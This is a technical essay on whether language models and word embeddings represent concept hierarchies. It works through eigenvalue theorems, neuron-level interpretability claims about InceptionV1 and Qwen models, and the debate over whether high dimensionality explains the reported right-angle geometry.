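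$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 & 0.0625 & 0.0625\\ 0.25 & 1 & 0.0625 & 0.0625\\ 0.0625 & 0.0625 & 1 & 0.25\\ 0.0625 & 0.0625 & 0.25 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has four axes:

| Axis | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all words | + | + | + | + | 1.375 |
| plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 1.125 |
| flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.75 |

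We can check the second row by multiplying the flower row of the matrix by $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which gives $1 + 0.25 - 0.0625 - 0.0625 = 1.125$. The other three rows of the matrix give the same number, with the sign of the corresponding vector entry.

A two-dimensional space would keep only the first two axes. Flower and tree would have identical vectors, as would bird and fish, so the space would distinguish only plants from animals. Further dimensions separate these siblings, so a larger space allows finer distinctions, much as a larger dictionary does, but without a sparsity penalty.

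### Why broad branches come first

The two theorems extend this pattern to whole trees, including the general words. They apply to trees in which every word above the bottom level has two children, and Nava and Wyart generalize them to any fixed number of children.

According to the first theorem, each axis either gives the same value to all words at the same depth, or contrasts the branches below one particular word and is zero everywhere else. This is because the tree is symmetric. Swapping the two branches below "animal" changes no distances in the tree, and a word outside them, such as "flower", is equally far from "bird" and "fish". Its similarities to the two therefore cancel in any contrast between them.

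The second theorem concerns the order of the eigenvalues. The largest belongs to an axis on which all words have the same sign. Each branching point also has its own strongest axis, and the eigenvalue of that axis is never smaller for a higher branching point than for a lower one. This holds because the matrix for a small subtree appears unchanged inside the matrix for a larger one, and enlarging a symmetric matrix in this way cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue.

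For example, adding "plant", "animal" and "organism" to the four words raises the eigenvalue of the axis for plants against animals, which now includes the words "plant" and "animal", from 1.125 to 1.5. The eigenvalues of the sibling splits stay at 0.75. However, the theorem's ordering applies only to the strongest axis at each branching point. A second axis that also contrasts the plant and animal branches has an eigenvalue of 0.375, lower than those of the sibling splits.

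Real data will show these axes less neatly. The two sibling splits have equal eigenvalues, so small fluctuations can mix them into an axis that separates flower and bird from tree and fish. WordNet's branches also differ in size and shape, and none of them has the exact symmetry.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the assumption, Nava and Wyart counted pairs of words up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They used 11,735 nouns from WordNet. The average entry of $M^\star$ fell roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ in the tree:

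$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

Each extra step therefore multiplies the average by about 0.29. On this curve, siblings average about 0.17 and words four steps apart about 0.014. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and the theorems do not account for this variation.

They then sampled trees of 15 words, with four levels and two children per word, taking up to 5,000 trees under each of 21 root words such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree they compared the $k$ strongest axes that the curve predicts with the $k$ strongest axes of the actual word vectors:

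$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big\|U_k^\top V_k\big\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of axes, and the formula adds up the squared dot products between them. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ if one set is random. Comparing whole spaces avoids the problem of mixed axes.

Both word2vec vectors and the whitened output vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above two shuffled controls. One control reassigned vectors to words across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so a score above it must reflect how the words are arranged, not just which words are in the tree. The result did not depend on the exponential curve or on whitening. It also held for most of the 144 roots that had enough descendants for a tree of seven words.

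Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ instead of training word2vec, so this test mainly shows that the word counts follow the tree closely enough for the theorems to apply. Gemma's agreement is more informative because Gemma learned by predicting the next token.

Still, agreement with the predicted axes doesn't show that Gemma inherited them from word counts. The theorems hold for any vectors whose similarity depends only on distance in the tree, whatever the cause. In a simple version of the earlier construction, "flower" is the sum of an organism part, a plant part and a flower-specific part, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A word's dot product with itself is 3, with its sibling 2, and with a word from the other branch 1. The eigenvalues are 7, 3, 1 and 1, in the same order as before. Nava and Wyart say their account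 predicts this coarse-to-fine order and the functional account of Park and colleagues does not, but this simple version of the orthogonal view implies it too. The better evidence for the statistical view is that the geometry appears in vectors built from word counts alone.

### Right angles without a steering requirement

The same holds for the right angles. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the fitted curve, so that the similarity of two words depended only on their distance in the tree. They then applied Park and colleagues' estimator for concept vectors and measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines clustered near 0 for both the artificial vectors and Gemma's output vectors. With randomly chosen parents, they were far from 0 in both cases.

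A simplified calculation suggests why. If the concept vector for "animal" is the average of bird and fish in the four-word example, then

$$\text{animal}\cdot\text{bird} = \frac{1 + 0.25}{2} = 0.625, \qquad \text{animal}\cdot\text{animal} = \frac{1 + 1 + 2\times 0.25}{4} = 0.625.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\text{animal}\cdot(\text{bird} - \text{animal}) = 0$. The right angle arises because bird and fish are equally similar to their average. WordNet is less symmetrical and the estimator is more complicated than an average, so the artificial vectors were, unsurprisingly, only approximately at right angles.

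The theorem of Park and colleagues still holds, because vectors that meet the steering requirement must have right angles however they arose. But right angles in a model are not evidence that training favoured clean steering. Nava and Wyart conclude that function does not drive the geometry, but their experiments show only that function isn't needed to explain it.

### Changing the text

Researchers have tested two other kinds of structure by removing the relevant sentences, and the geometry remained in both cases. One might have expected it to disappear if co-occurrence produces it.

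Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues studied the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). The vectors for the months form a circle in both word2vec and large language models. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, and the researchers prove that this symmetry produces a circle, much as the symmetry of a tree produces branch contrasts. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions.

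They explain this by the season's effect on many other words. January and February can end up close together because both appear near words like "snow", even if no sentence contains both months. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen similarly persist after all the word pairs involved are removed from the corpus.

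These results fit a statistical account in which a word's position depends on how it co-occurs with the whole vocabulary. They also make the account harder to refute, because deleting the obvious sentences is not enough. Nava and Wyart did not run such a deletion experiment on a taxonomy. A stricter experiment would train a language model on text whose co-occurrence statistics imply a different tree from the words' definitions, then check which tree the vectors follow.

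### An earlier theory of learning broad distinctions first

Psychologists have noticed that children usually learn to tell animals from plants before they can tell birds from fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that a simple network learns in the same order. Its input is an item, such as a canary, and its target output is a list of the item's properties. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so a single layer could compute the same function, and the second layer changes only how the network learns.

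Suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. Each item then shares two properties with its sibling (the other animal or the other plant) and one with each item in the other branch. Singular value decomposition, which plays the role that eigenvectors played above, splits the table of items and properties into distinctions of different strengths. These strengths, the singular values, are proportional to $\sqrt7$ for what all items share, $\sqrt3$ for animals against plants, and 1 for the difference between the siblings in each pair.

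Saxe and colleagues proved that if the weights start out very small, the network learns a distinction with singular value $s$ in a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is the small starting strength. Leaving aside the logarithm, the network in this example needs only about 58% as long to separate animals from plants as to separate canary from salmon. Each distinction also arrives fairly suddenly after a long period of little change. In a network with one layer, the factor $1/s$ disappears and all distinctions develop at nearly the same time.

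The theory also predicts that once the network has separated animals from plants but not birds from fish, it will partly attribute flying to salmon. This error grows and then fades as the network learns the finer distinction, and it never occurs in one-layer networks.

Saxe and colleagues found that finer distinctions can be stronger than broad ones, and so come first, if the groups within a category are very unlike each other. In the four-word matrix, changing the similarity between siblings from 0.25 to −0.25 would lower the eigenvalue for plants against animals to 0.625 and raise the eigenvalues for the sibling splits to 1.25. Nava and Wyart exclude this case by assuming that co-occurrence stays positive and decreases with distance.

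Saxe and colleagues explain the order in which a network learns from a table of items and properties that already contains the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart explain the shape of the finished vectors, using only unlabelled text. The simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues connects the two theories, because it learns the axes of $M^\star$ one at a time, each in a time roughly proportional to $1/\lambda_k$. In word2vec, the axes with the largest eigenvalues should therefore appear first and be the most prominent at the end of training.

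### From word2vec to language models

None of this describes how transformers, the networks behind current language models, are trained. Word2vec uses the same vector for "bat" in text about caves and text about baseball, while a transformer computes a new activation vector for every occurrence. Nava and Wyart avoided this problem by choosing words that have one dominant meaning and are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Their main tests used output vectors, which also do not change with context. When they prompted Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with only the word itself, they could still detect the predicted axes in the middle layers, but the agreement was much weaker.

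In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use a table of which words ever follow which contexts, instead of pairs of nearby words. They argue that next-token training arranges the vectors for words and contexts along the table's main axes. In their small example, which uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest axis separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. They also show that stronger axes develop faster, although this analysis uses squared error instead of the usual training loss.

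However, the theory assumes that training can set the vector for each context freely, while a transformer has to compute it from the words in that context. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, but Gemma 2B has far fewer.

There is still little evidence from real training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to test whether the output vectors of Pythia models reflected 35 WordNet categories over the course of training. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from chance, 0.50, to 0.87. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. This fits the idea that models learn simple word statistics early. But the categories are all broad, such as nouns for animals, so the experiment doesn't show whether "animal" emerges before "bird".

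### Origin and use

A model may inherit a structure from word statistics and still rely on it. For example, Karkada and colleagues trace the circular representation of months to co-occurrence, but they also cite work suggesting that circular representations help language models answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. They cite similar findings for numbers and years, which lie along a curve that models use to count up and down. Nava and Wyart likewise acknowledge that the geometry of a taxonomy may be useful to a model, though word counts cannot show whether a model uses it.

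## The view that individual neurons already hold the hierarchy

Word statistics may explain why a model groups dogs with wolves, but they don't show which parts of the network do the grouping. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that individual neurons do it. On this view, small networks have neurons for coarse concepts and larger ones have neurons for finer concepts, so researchers can study the levels of the hierarchy without training a dictionary.

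In a transformer, the neurons in question are the hidden units of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, one of the two main components of each layer. Each neuron reads the activation vector $x$, computes a single number $a$, and adds $a\,w$ to the vector that passes on to later layers. In many recent models,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x).$$

The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed once training ends. SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, so the first factor, the gate, is almost zero when $g\cdot x$ is far below zero. The second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can add $w$ on some inputs and subtract it on others. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and assesses them separately.

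Because $w$ is fixed, a neuron whose activation has the same sign for dogs and wolves pushes the activation vector in the same direction for both. It could supply the canine part of the earlier example, but other neurons would have to supply the difference between dogs and wolves.

### One car neuron or many

Cammarata modernized the architecture of the image classifier InceptionV1 and trained versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars. If networks dealt with a shortage of neurons through superposition, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things instead. Cammarata judges the neurons broadly interpretable at every size.

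DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The original layer had neurons for curves at particular angles, while the 10 remaining neurons responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, rather than to random mixtures.

These results look like feature splitting, but the experiments used no SAE, so an SAE's sparsity penalty can't have caused them. They are closer to the four-word example from the statistical view, in which a space with few dimensions kept only the broad contrast between plants and animals.

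Dictionaries with 512 and 16,384 latents can describe the same model, but a small and a large InceptionV1 are separate networks. Finding levels by comparing their neurons therefore requires a second network, even though reading a neuron doesn't. The comparison shows that the smaller network learns coarser categories. It doesn't show that the large network has a neuron for cars in general alongside its neurons for specific cars, as a hierarchy within one model would require. If the general neuron has split completely, the large network may represent "car" only through what the specific neurons have in common.

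### Categories that cut across a taxonomy

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. According to DeepTech深科技, fox faces and some flames and jets of water also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that the 2020 paper "Zoom In" used to introduce superposition, in which a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata argues that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has matching sides (summarised in 高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). The training images contained far more dogs than cars, so when researchers synthesised an image to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible, the result looked like a dog. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers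 the supposed hidden car signal, and knows of no other such published circuit.

If these readings are right, a neuron can represent one coherent property that has no place in WordNet. Some cat faces and some car fronts are V-shaped, for example, but "V-shaped" is not a kind of animal or vehicle. A neuron that responds consistently to this shape would look like a mixture of cats and cars when compared with a taxonomy. A hierarchy of neurons might also follow shape or pose more than the categories people name.

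Cammarata explains most other apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from existing ones, as a tree branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The process branches but does not produce a taxonomy. In a taxonomy, the same relation holds at every step. A dog is a canine and a canine is an animal, so a dog is an animal. In the neuron's chain, "diy" shares letters with "iy" but shares its meaning with "do it yourself", so neither relation holds across the whole chain. This neuron also started with something narrow and added related items, whereas the car neuron covered a broad category that larger networks divide.

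In another example from the essay, which 高 recounts, a neuron might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses could then spread to other yellow things through colour, to balls through roundness, to dogs that appear in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. Each step may be reasonable, but a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so the explanation needs evidence about the order in which the responses appeared.

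Cammarata has some evidence of this kind. The idea dates from a subsection of a 2021 paper on neurons in a model of images and text, before Cammarata had watched neurons grow during training. Cammarata has since retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They seemed to spread into nearby territory, but what counts as nearby is still a judgement. A stricter test would measure how often the same observer finds an equally convincing chain between inputs from two unrelated neurons. Until someone runs that test, recursive generalization is a hypothesis that fits the cases Cammarata has examined.

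### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

The essay's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

An earlier OpenAI project from 2023, which Cammarata started, found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind such figures, reporting that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The models, the tools and the standard of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise does not measure progress.

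The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor includes. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool that considered only the text before each activation also gave this neuron apparently unrelated jobs, many of which turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

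The inputs that activate a neuron above a high threshold are always a subset of those above a lower one, whatever the neuron represents. So the Titanic neuron's strong response to one ship and weaker response to voyages in general is not evidence of a taxonomy. Steam engines also activate the neuron, and they are not a broader category that includes the Titanic.

The audit also doesn't establish how general each neuron's function is. A neuron active on both dogs and wolves could detect canines in general, or it could detect dogs and wolves as two related concepts. Both possibilities would support the claim that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but the neuron would represent a parent concept only if it detects canines in general.

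A more demanding test measured whether explanations predict new activations. DeepTech深科技 reports that AI agents studied 200 random neurons and used their explanations to write texts that should activate each neuron, along with texts of similar meaning that should not. Where the positive explanations could be evaluated, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly. Only 11% of the similar texts activated it. The similar texts are useful because a neuron described as a "dog" neuron should activate on dogs but not on wolves. An explanation can still pass this test while leaving out some of what the neuron does.

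### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested the view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or experts. They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which gives some justification for focusing on strong activations.

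They then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to the circuits in which they occurred, tracing which earlier neurons drove the activations and which later neurons the activations affected. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

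The last part of the study tested written descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description alone. Substituting these for the missing activity reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

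These tests provide stronger evidence than the audit does, because a description that merely sounded plausible would predict poorly. But random text is too easy a comparison for testing hierarchy, since the descriptions "dog", "canine" and "animal" would all distinguish a passage about dogs from a random one. The tests would need passages about wolves, cats and birds to show which description fits the neuron best.

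*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern about the choice of texts. It proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, because interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected.

The sparsity result comes from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models. It asked how many neurons each model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In these four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share of neurons fell with size but the number rose:

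| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose. This complicates the idea that larger models simply divide broad neurons into narrow ones. If one car neuron became fifty neurons for specific cars, a token about a particular car would still need only one of them. The rise suggests that larger models also do more computation on each token, although some of the increase may just reflect their greater number of layers.

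Goodfire's own figure also depends on what it includes. Tigges and colleagues did not alter or count a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens first, and a neuron's concept may be narrow only within the group of tokens its expert receives. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire studied.

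### What a neuron adds to the output

Descriptions of when a neuron is active can miss what it contributes, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the vectors that neurons add in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two prompts with little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but an automated description of when it activates did not mention the name.

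To read these vectors, they used the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to express. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation. One slightly changes the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and records how the final layer responds. Averaged over many prompts and positions, the responses form a matrix $J_\ell$. For a neuron that adds $w$, the effect on the score of token $y$ is then roughly proportional to

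$$\gamma(y)\cdot J_\ell\,w,$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the token's output vector. A neuron that subtracts $w$ has the opposite effect.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts together in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the most direct evidence against arbitrary mixtures, because it concerns what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. However, a concept is related to its parents, children and siblings in a hierarchy. A neuron that added both "dog" and "animal", or both "dog" and "wolf", would not count as a mixture, so the result is compatible with several different hierarchies or with no hierarchy.

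They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers can therefore compare a neuron for a general concept in one layer with a neuron for a specific concept in another more directly than they might have expected.

Making a model get a fact wrong, on the other hand, usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model might similarly still correctly classify a dog as an animal after losing any one "animal" neuron. In Part 2 of the study (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can thus be useful for steering a model even if it doesn't respond to every instance of a concept.

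### Why latents and neurons rarely match

If neurons already hold the concepts that SAEs find, many latents should have a neuron that is active on the same tokens. Templeton and colleagues looked for such neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the latent.

This shows that the two methods divide the model's activity differently, but not that the neurons are meaningless. A hierarchy alone could produce low correlations. Suppose that an "animal" neuron is active on 10% of tokens, and a "dog" latent on 0.5%, all of them among that 10%. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

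$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005\,(1-0.1)}{0.1\,(1-0.005)}} \approx 0.21.$$

The latent is a perfect child of the neuron, but the pair still falls below the threshold. Templeton and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against a one-to-one match between latents and neurons, but weak evidence about whether latents are children of neurons. The result is equally compatible with latents that correspond to groups of neurons, where no single neuron is closely related to the latent.

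SAEs may also be more useful in some parts of a model than in others. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet worked on the residual stream, the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer, to which every earlier neuron contributes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, SAEs could be useful for the residual stream while the neurons remain readable without them. This argument is theoretical, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and use the neurons to trace how a model produces an output.

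The essay's larger claim, that researchers are much closer to understanding whole networks, has met more resistance. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

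Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This is important for hierarchies because a large network could have interpretable neurons for labradors, poodles and wolves but represent "canine" only through their joint activity. Describing each neuron separately, even accurately, would then reveal the specific concepts but miss the general one.

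## Does the geometry reflect meaning or only high dimension?

Park and colleagues found right angles where their theory predicts them, but this is weak evidence if almost any set of words would produce the same angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that it would. They attribute the right angles and the simplices to the large number of dimensions and the whitening step rather than to meaning.

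The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, and two random vectors are usually within two or three degrees of a right angle.

Whitening makes real word vectors vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards being nearly perpendicular, like random vectors. If all the whitened vectors had the same length, their squared cosines would average about 1/2,048 over all pairs, as for random vectors, whatever the words meant. The definition of a causal inner product doesn't rule this out. It requires concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular, and an inner product that makes nearly all concepts perpendicular also meets that requirement.

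However, some pairs can differ greatly from the average over all pairs. A word could have a cosine of 0.2 with 1,000 of the 256,000 words in the vocabulary, and those pairs would account for only about a third of its average. So whitening makes a right angle between two concepts the default, without erasing similarities between related words.

### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on new word lists. One list had five nonsense categories, each with about 100 random objects chosen by ChatGPT. The plots for these categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals. They then replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones and still got both patterns for the real animal categories. Random vectors contain no information about animals, so such plots can't show that Gemma learned this geometry.

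The simplices are the easiest result to explain by high dimension alone. Almost any three vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a triangle, and another random vector will almost certainly lie outside any shape formed by a few others, so simplices are not evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. They were a main result in the June 2024 version of the paper by Park and colleagues, but the final version moved them to an appendix.

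The test with emotion words was less clear. Golechha and colleagues expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, but the two looked perpendicular in their plot, and they took this as another case of the hierarchical right angle. Kiho Park, whose paper they were criticising, replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. The hierarchical relation requires the second cosine to be 0, while two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71. By this measure, joy and sadness look nearly unrelated, not like a parent and child.

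The two sides also disagree about whether opposite concepts should have vectors that point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues argue that they need not, because some texts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. Golechha and colleagues remain concerned that if they don't, steering a model by reversing the "sadness" direction would not lead to joy.

### An invented hierarchy of six words

Golechha and colleagues also give an example small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a vocabulary has only six words, $a$ to $f$, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. An invented category, "blegg", contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, and another, "rube", contains $d$, $e$ and $f$. The bleggs come in three kinds with one word each, "lant" for $a$, "nant" for $b$ and "blip" for $c$.

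According to Park and colleagues' theory, all bleggs must have the same projection on the blegg direction, and the length of the blegg vector must equal that projection. The direction is $(a+b+c)/\sqrt{3}$ and each blegg projects onto it at $1/\sqrt{3}$, so the vector is the average of the three words:

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \frac{a+b+c}{3}.$$

"Lant" has only one word, so its vector is $a$. The parent is then at right angles to the difference between child and parent:

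$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \frac13 - \frac{3}{9} = 0.$$

Golechha and colleagues use the sum $a+b+c$ instead of the average. With the sum, the result is $1-3=-2$, so this relation fails. Their conclusion still holds once the sum is corrected to the average. With either the sum or the average, blegg and "blegg minus rube" are also both perpendicular to "lant minus nant".

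The right angles in the example don't depend on what the words mean, since any other way of sorting the six words would give the same ones. Each word in a category has the same dot product with the category's average, so the average of any subset does too. A real vocabulary has far more words than dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues expect the relations to hold approximately, with errors on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

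However, perpendicular words are not enough to produce this result. Suppose someone wrongly treats "rube" as the parent of "lant". The dot product is then

$$\ell_{\text{rube}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{rube}}) = 0 - \frac13,$$

which corresponds to a cosine of −0.5. The true parent gives 0 only because its average includes the child's word. The objection therefore combines two effects: high dimension makes unrelated concepts perpendicular, while nested word lists make a parent perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. Separating them requires different controls.

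### Three controls

The first version of the paper had no control for the angles. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and said the second version, uploaded in October 2024, added them in response to the criticism.

One control replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. Park and colleagues found cosines far from 0 in this case, so high dimension alone does not produce the relation. This is what the "rube" calculation predicts. If a child vector $c$ and an unrelated vector $r$ are perpendicular, the cosine between $c - r$ and $r$ is

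$$-\frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|r\|^2}},$$

or −0.71 when they have the same length. But the value depends on the lengths, and broad concepts tend to have shorter vectors. An unrelated concept with a vector a third as long as the child's would give about −0.32. A true parent is always broader than its child while a random concept may not be, so part of the difference between them could come from breadth. A fairer control would choose random parents with as many words as the true ones.

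Another control shuffles the output vectors among the words but keeps the WordNet lists. The "mammal" list is still a subset of the "animal" list, but the vectors attached to the words are now arbitrary. Park's illustration is a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" inside a parent category that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The right angles remained after the shuffle, so the objection is correct that the ones Park and colleagues first reported, using the full word lists, are not evidence of meaning. They acknowledge that set inclusion produces these right angles and explain why in an appendix.

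The remaining control removes this effect by estimating each concept from its own random 70% of words, chosen independently. The parent's sample then lacks some of the words in the child's sample. A simplified calculation, using averages in place of the actual estimator, shows what should happen to shuffled vectors. Suppose a parent has 100 words and its child has 50 of them, all with perpendicular vectors of length 1. The samples contain 70 and 35 words, with about 24.5 in common, so

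$$\text{parent}\cdot\text{child} = \frac{24.5}{70\times 35} = 0.0100, \qquad \text{parent}\cdot\text{parent} = \frac{1}{70} \approx 0.0143.$$

The two no longer cancel, and the cosine between the parent and "child minus parent" becomes about −0.24. For a child with a quarter of the parent's words, it would be about −0.16. Park and colleagues found that the shuffled vectors were no longer at right angles. Their cosines were around −0.2, which is about nine standard deviations from 0 for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. With the original vectors, the cosines stayed close to 0.

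The original vectors can do this if words in a category share a component. Suppose each of the 100 words also has the same "animal" component of length 1. The two dot products become 1.0100 and 1.0143. Their difference is the same as before, but the parent vector is now about eight times as long, so the cosine is only −0.03. The shared component makes the result depend much less on which words the two samples have in common.

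This is evidence that the geometry reflects something about the words, because shuffling changes only which vector belongs to which word. However, it mainly shows that the words in a category have much in common. The 0.2 gap between real and shuffled vectors comes from sampling, so it does not measure how precisely Gemma satisfies the theory.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the conference version of the objection, appeared after these controls and still describes the results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This is fair for the simplices and for right angles estimated from full word lists. It does not explain why real vectors stay at right angles, and shuffled vectors don't, when each concept has its own sample of words.

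Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts also shows that high-dimensional spaces don't automatically produce right angles. The same estimator did not produce right angles between parents and differences in that study. Each concept had its own collection of texts, so nested lists did not force this result.

### Held-out words and siblings

The six-word example also shows why it matters to test a concept vector on words that were not used to estimate it. In Park and colleagues' test, words in the category should score 1. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all help to estimate "blegg", each of them scores exactly 1, although the category is meaningless. If the estimate uses only $a$ and $b$, the remaining word scores

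$$\frac{c\cdot(a+b)/2}{\|(a+b)/2\|^2} = 0.$$

This weakens the evidence from the animal plots. The words cluster around the corners of the simplex, as the theory predicts, but if the plots show the same words that were used to estimate the vectors, words from nonsense categories would cluster there too.

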